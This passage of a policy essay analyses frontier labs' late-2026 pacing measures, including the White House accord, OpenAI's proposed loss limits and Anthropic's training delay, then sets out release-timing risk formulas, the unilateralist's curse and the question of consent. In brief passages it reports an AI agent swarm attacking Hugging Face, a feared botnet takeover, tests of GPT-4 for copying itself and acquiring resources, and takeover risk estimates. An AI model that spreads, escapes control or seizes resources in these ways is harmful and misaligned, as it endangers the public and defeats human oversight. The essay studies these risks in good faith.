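Amodei told Perrigo that his decision in 2022 was like a prisoner's dilemma, because the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. A lab that expects its rivals to wait too can afford to be more patient. In the last four months of 2026, labs and the White House produced several promises and proposals of this kind:

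| Measure | What it binds | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, to controls and audits | Outside evaluators and company boards |
| Anthropic's training delay | One training run, for at least six weeks | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research use of each new frontier model | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing until labs agree on a limit | Nobody named so far |
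| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier labs in the United States, if Congress passes it | Government agencies or licensed testers |

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September. First, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wanted to act quickly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

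Only the commitment to give evaluators access bound Anthropic immediately. That access matters for the rest of the plan because the evaluators would examine training as well as finished models. A rival could then learn whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down, without having to wait for its next product.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Basu, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

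The accord sets out how companies should check their work but doesn't limit how fast they develop models, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allow. A company that ignored the layers would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the future "laws or regulations" mentioned in the accord. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to regard the matter as settled, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

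### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI came closer to proposing a speed limit on 22 November, when Pachocki published the pretraining losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including one unreleased model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. At a loss of 0.69, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

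Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning.

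Labs split text into tokens differently, so a limit on loss per token would not treat their models equally. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove much of this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could assemble such a set fairly easily.

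A more serious weakness is that models also gain capability after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of that progress, including some very large gains in ability.

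Larsen and colleagues also worry about cheating. A lab could train an excellent model that never uses the letter Z, and its measured loss would be infinite because it would give any text containing that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using, which would build up an overhang. Even so, they favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges whether labs comply, because it would gain time and they expect labs to improve the standard as they go.

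Anthropic answered twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included the company's loss curve and said Kaplan was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and stressed that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic manager, had treated OpenAI's disclosure as a test of whether Anthropic would cooperate. Kaplan's reply meets the easier part of that test, since publishing figures is a smaller concession than accepting a limit. Publishing them is still a costly signal in CSET's sense, because rivals won't forget what they learned from the figures.

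That day Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in a single training run, 机器之心 reports. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model, although it also counts later fine-tuning. A limit on computing power alone could therefore miss some of the strongest models, which is one reason to look for measures like loss.

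### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September because of one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

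Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell a real delay from a convenient one. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and now need its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. Amodei says Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, who could check training schedules and chip use. Outsiders would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish what they found.

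Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. This will delay research by less than 14 days, since researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays them by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For a model that makes research 30% faster, the 14-day wait causes a delay of about three days.

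Amodei wants the law to require more. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, a lab would lose between 14 and 21 days per model. A 90-day wait would also affect a lab more if it trained models as often as Anthropic did in autumn 2026, because the lab would often have a newer model before it could use the last one for research.

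His outline for a law goes beyond waiting periods. It includes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The government would also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Unlike Anthropic's promises, such a law would bind labs that disagreed with it.

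Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human abilities grew. OpenAI can't apply these limits until somebody decides how to compare a model's intelligence with a person's.

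### Whom the rules would favour

Some critics think the leading labs want rules that keep them in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Amodei's September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He notes that Amodei was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and that Amodei wants governments to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, and trading began on 19 November, eleven days before the company announced its training delay. Altman said OpenAI would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

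Whether a rule protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose Anthropic leads by three months. If every lab postpones its next model by six weeks, Anthropic still leads by three months. If all labs agree to stop at the same capability until six months after the leader reaches it, the others catch up while Anthropic waits. A common limit of the kind Pachocki proposes would therefore hurt the leader more than a common delay. A fixed schedule of audits would hurt smaller labs most, because they have less revenue to pay for them.

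Karpf's doubts about embedded evaluators are harder to answer. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people earning far more; he has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If Anthropic pays the evaluators as much as its own staff, they will depend on it for their income, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A law could solve part of this problem by guaranteeing evaluators access and paying them from a levy on all labs.

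Amodei's November proposal would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and would not let a company escape liability for harm just because it had obeyed AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both provisions. They would expose Anthropic to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which weakens the charge that Amodei merely wants to shut out competitors. However, a company with $81 billion of new money can bear those risks more easily than a start-up.

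None of these measures binds Chinese labs, which limits how long American ones can wait. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, a complete halt longer than that would give them the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese labs have begun to fall behind because distillation has become harder, which would allow a longer wait. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not slow either country's labs.

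## How to weigh a particular release

A lab with a finished model can compare releasing it now with waiting until a rival releases something similar. As before, T is the counterfactual delay in months. Releasing now changes the risk of extinction by roughly

a × k × T + c − g.

Here k is the share of T by which dangerous systems arrive earlier, and a is the amount of risk one more month of preparation would remove. Multiplying a, k and T gives the risk added by losing that preparation time. The risk added by sharper competition is c, for instance because rivals cut their testing. The risk the release removes is g, for instance because users find faults or governments act on a warning.

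### The break-even delay

Nobody has measured these quantities, so all the values below are illustrative. Say that a is 0.1 percentage points, k is 0.5, c is 0.1 points and g is 0.3 points. The release leaves the risk unchanged when

T = (g − c)/(a × k) = 0.2/0.05 = 4 months.

Releasing now adds 0.1 points to the risk if the rival is six months behind, but removes 0.1 points if the rival is two months behind.

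| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| k is 1 | 2 months |
| k is 0.2 | 10 months |
| a is 0.4 points | 1 month |
| g is 0.2 points | 2 months |
| g is 0.1 points | None |

If a launch makes the field 25% faster, as in an earlier example, it brings dangerous systems forward by a fifth of the delay, so k is 0.2. Assuming a k of 0.5 is much more pessimistic, because the launch would have to double the field's speed.

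Using the most likely T instead of the average can reverse the answer. For the earlier rival with a most likely delay of two months and an average of 8.4, the formula gives a 0.1-point fall in risk using two months and a 0.22-point rise using 8.4.

Treating c as fixed is a simplification. If a rival is going to launch next week, its release will set off much the same competition, so going first adds little to it. If c grows steadily from zero to 0.1 points as T goes from zero to six months, the break-even delay rises from 4 months to 4.5.

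The safety gain can shrink in the same way. If a rival's launch would warn the public a week later, going first adds only a week of warning. If c and g both shrank in proportion to T, a close rival would make the release matter less but could not turn a harmful release into a helpful one. To justify launching just ahead of a rival, a lab therefore needs a gain that doesn't shrink with T, such as a safer product that keeps customers away from a careless competitor.

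The formula so far covers only the effects of timing and competition. The lab must also add the direct harm that its model might do, excluding harm that would have happened anyway once the rival launched. Direct harm of 0.1 points cuts the break-even delay from 4 months to 2, and at 0.2 points no delay is short enough to break even.

To estimate direct harm, a lab needs tests of the model it will sell. Before GPT-4's launch, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at doing so. But OpenAI acknowledged that the centre had tested earlier versions without fine-tuning them, and that the version that went on sale was better at solving problems.

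### How much a month is worth

The value of a is especially hard to estimate. In Gan's main scenario, where racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, slowing the whole field by a month removes 8.3 points of cumulative hazard. Because only a quarter of possible futures avoid catastrophe, this lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. In his scenario with a 25% risk, the same slowdown lowers the risk by about 1.3 points. If the rest of the example stays the same, these two values give a break-even delay of six to nine days.

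Those figures apply to a month during the takeoff to superhuman AI, when far more is at stake than in an ordinary year. They also depend on safety researchers using the time well. If the researchers learned nothing, Gan's model would give a negative value for a, because people would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer without getting any better at controlling them.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of careful work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. That difference averages nearly 0.6 percentage points a month over the ten years. His plans also differ in political will and spending on safety, so extra time can explain only part of the gap.

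### Restricted, delayed and quiet releases

A lab has other choices besides selling a model now or waiting for a rival. The next table uses the original example with a rival six months behind and 0.1 points of direct harm added. Again, all figures are illustrative and in percentage points.

| Option | Lost preparation | Competition | Direct harm | Safety gain | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
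| General release now | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Quiet general release now | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| General release in three months | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Restricted release now | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

A quiet launch slightly reduces both the speed-up and the competition. It also warns fewer people, so in this example it achieves nothing overall.

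Waiting three months halves the lab's head start on its rival but gives it time to improve its safeguards. The lab could also release a smaller model first. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes this as staged release, in which the company releases larger models only if it sees no meaningful misuse of the smaller one.

A restricted release reduces all the harms but usually gives up some of the gain. Hacking may be an exception, because the gain can depend on attackers not having the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that chooses when to give defenders and attackers a new model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch.

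Giving attackers and defenders a better model speeds up their work but doesn't make users install patches sooner. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Keeping the new model from everyone gives defenders no advantage either. For Mythos Preview, the lab does best by giving defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks, which brings the frequency back to 0.27.

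The 24 weeks are only a rough guide. Landolt and colleagues took their success rates from five simulated experts, all running on the same AI model, and the best window falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix instead of two. Their estimate also leaves out rival labs, although defenders keep their advantage only while no other lab gives attackers an equivalent model. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for 24 weeks from 7 April, the window would have ended on 22 September, three weeks after OpenAI reported similar abilities in Astra.

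### When going first is easiest to defend

With direct harm d included, the break-even delay is (g − c − d)/(a × k). If the safety gain is smaller than the harm from competition and the direct harm combined, a lab can't justify releasing first on safety grounds, however close its rival is.

Going first is easiest to defend when a rival is able and willing to launch a comparable model soon, whatever the lab does. It also helps if competitors would learn nothing new from the model, since k and c are then small. The lab should be able to name a safety gain that it could not get by launching second or by giving the model to a few partners. It should also be able to withdraw the model if something goes wrong, which it can't do after publishing the weights. An ordinary update to a coding assistant might meet all these conditions, though its safety gain might also be close to zero.

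Releasing first is especially hard to justify for a lab that is many months ahead and has the first product of a new kind, since rivals would learn the most from its launch. It is even harder to justify if rivals have been holding back similar models out of caution and might stop doing so. If the model could escape human control, direct harm may outweigh everything else. Such a lab might still have a good reason to warn governments, but it can do that with a demonstration instead of a release.

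Some cases fall between these two. A lab that is far ahead may have a model that would greatly help defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A long lead then counts against general release but makes a restricted release more useful, because the lead gives defenders more time.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five labs could each release a model that would make the world less safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 67%.

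When any one of several parties can act alone, the party with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and the most optimistic of several honest estimates is usually too high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even if everyone wants only the common good and nobody is biased. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

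Real labs' errors are correlated, since they use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. This lowers the chance of a wrong release, which would be 20% if all five labs always made the same mistakes. Commercial interest raises it. If each lab's chance of error rose to 30% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong release would be 83%.

The curse also helps explain why labs so often believe that someone else would release a model anyway. In the original example, a lab that judges the model correctly still faces a 59% chance that at least one of the other four will release it. The lab is right to predict that a rival will probably go ahead, but only because a rival will probably misjudge the model.

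A similar problem arises when any one party can block a plan, such as a pause that depends on every competitor joining. If five labs each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause would have a 67% chance of failing.

### Three remedies and their limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position lower their chance of acting alone by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

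The simplest approach is for labs to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve disagreements that come from different test results. But people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and sharing can be dangerous, because a lab that explains to its rivals why its model is safe might also teach them how to build it.

A lab can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It should ask what the release would be worth if every other lab had considered the same choice and decided not to release. Careful bidders make a similar correction at auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the value most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the estimated benefit should be before anyone acts, assuming that the true values of such decisions vary about as much as people's errors. The estimate should exceed about half the size of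 a typical error if there are two parties, and about the full size if there are four. In the example with a rival two months behind, the estimated benefit was 0.1 points. If four labs faced that choice and their estimates were typically wrong by 0.1 points, the release would be borderline.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues on similar grounds that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the unilateralist's curse, so the curse is not inherent to collective action. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do these calculations well. A lab would also need to know how many others had considered the same release and rejected it, and labs rarely announce such decisions.

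The third remedy is for each lab to keep its own opinion but let the group decide. If the five labs voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 67% to about 6%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

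A vote among labs would leave out most of the people it affects. Bostrom and colleagues add that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. This applies to frontier AI, where many of those who consider it too dangerous have declined to build it. Labs could defer to national law instead, but then the most permissive country would decide.

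*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole approach and defends people who act without wider approval. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disagreed. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the curse matters less where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone. AI labs face few such pressures, since investors, customers and the press all reward the lab that launches first.

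### Who should make the estimate

A lab that estimates T, c and g for its own model will make more money if it concludes that its rivals are close and its safeguards are excellent. In an investment model by Zhang and colleagues, a firm whose rivals keep pace would always rather jump ahead or fall back than stay level. A lab level with its competitors therefore has a strong commercial reason to conclude that releasing first is safe.

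The prospect of dying in a catastrophe doesn't make a lab's executives impartial about the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. So an executive may sincerely accept a risk that is too high for everyone else.

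No single group knows enough to estimate all the terms. The lab knows most about its own model, so it has to supply the evidence on direct harm, preferably with outside evaluators checking it. Forecasters with no stake in the launch can better judge when a rival would launch and how it would respond.

Panels of this kind already exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one that asked AI experts, successful forecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. A lab could ask a panel for two forecasts of this risk, one if it releases its model and one if it doesn't. But the difference might be only 0.1 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from the panel's ordinary disagreements. Questions about nearer events, such as the date of a rival's next launch or the length of its safety tests, would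 be more useful.

An ethics board could then use the forecasts to set release rules in advance, though a board that the company appoints and can dismiss would be only a partial safeguard. *Democratising AI* (2023) supports democratic checks on release decisions because fierce competition can make companies reckless. It cites the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an example of the damage one company's bad decision can do.

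Whoever makes the estimate should write it down before the launch and publish as much of it as is safe. Others could then compare the predicted delay with when rivals released, although rivals will partly be reacting to the launch. A lab that repeatedly expected competitors to release within two months, when they took a year, would have to explain why anyone should trust its next estimate.

### Risk imposed without consent

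Even an honest estimate doesn't settle whether a company may put other people's lives at risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no. Häggström writes that when Sam Altman decides whether to release a model, he asks almost none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake.

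Doctors need each patient's consent, but a similar rule for AI would let any one person block a project that affects everybody. Häggström accepts that such a rule would halt technological progress. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In the meantime, he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

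He also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, which he calls his "Faust parameter". If labs instead took a 2% risk with every release, and the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even if each of the 30 frontier models that Zhang and colleagues counted had added only 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total would be about 3 points.

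In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most developed reply to arguments like Häggström's. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds. On those assumptions, launching at once would raise average life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97%.

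Those daily deaths come to about 5.2 million a month, or 0.065% of everyone alive. If superintelligence prevented all these deaths as soon as it arrived, bringing it forward by a month would save as many lives as cutting extinction risk by 0.065 percentage points. Subtracting this benefit from a raises the break-even delay in the original example from 4 months to about 11. This overstates the benefit, because new treatments would take time to reach everyone. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born. Including them would make extinction a much greater loss and bring the break-even delay back towards 4 months.

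In many of Bostrom's cases, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, launching sooner if safety tests go well and later if they don't. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that most people would accept a substantial risk of dying soon for a chance to live to 1,000, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison supports Häggström, since a surgeon who is sure that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent.

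Bostrom's argument raises a difficulty for any such vote, because people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a majority chose to wait, some of the minority would die of diseases that an earlier launch might have cured, and they would not have agreed to that either. Even cautious plans impose risks. Rodriguez and Cox report that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under his own preferred plan, in which countries regulate their AI companies and verify each other's work. He likens it to playing Russian roulette with everyone but considers the alternatives worse.

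Most product launches carry a far smaller direct risk of extinction than Bostrom's examples, and no lab could hold a world vote before each one. Consent matters most when a lab estimates that a launch would add to the risk, because the lab would be exposing people to extra danger largely for its own benefit. If it estimates that the launch would reduce the risk, people have less reason to object to the launch, though they could still object to a company making that judgement about their lives in private.
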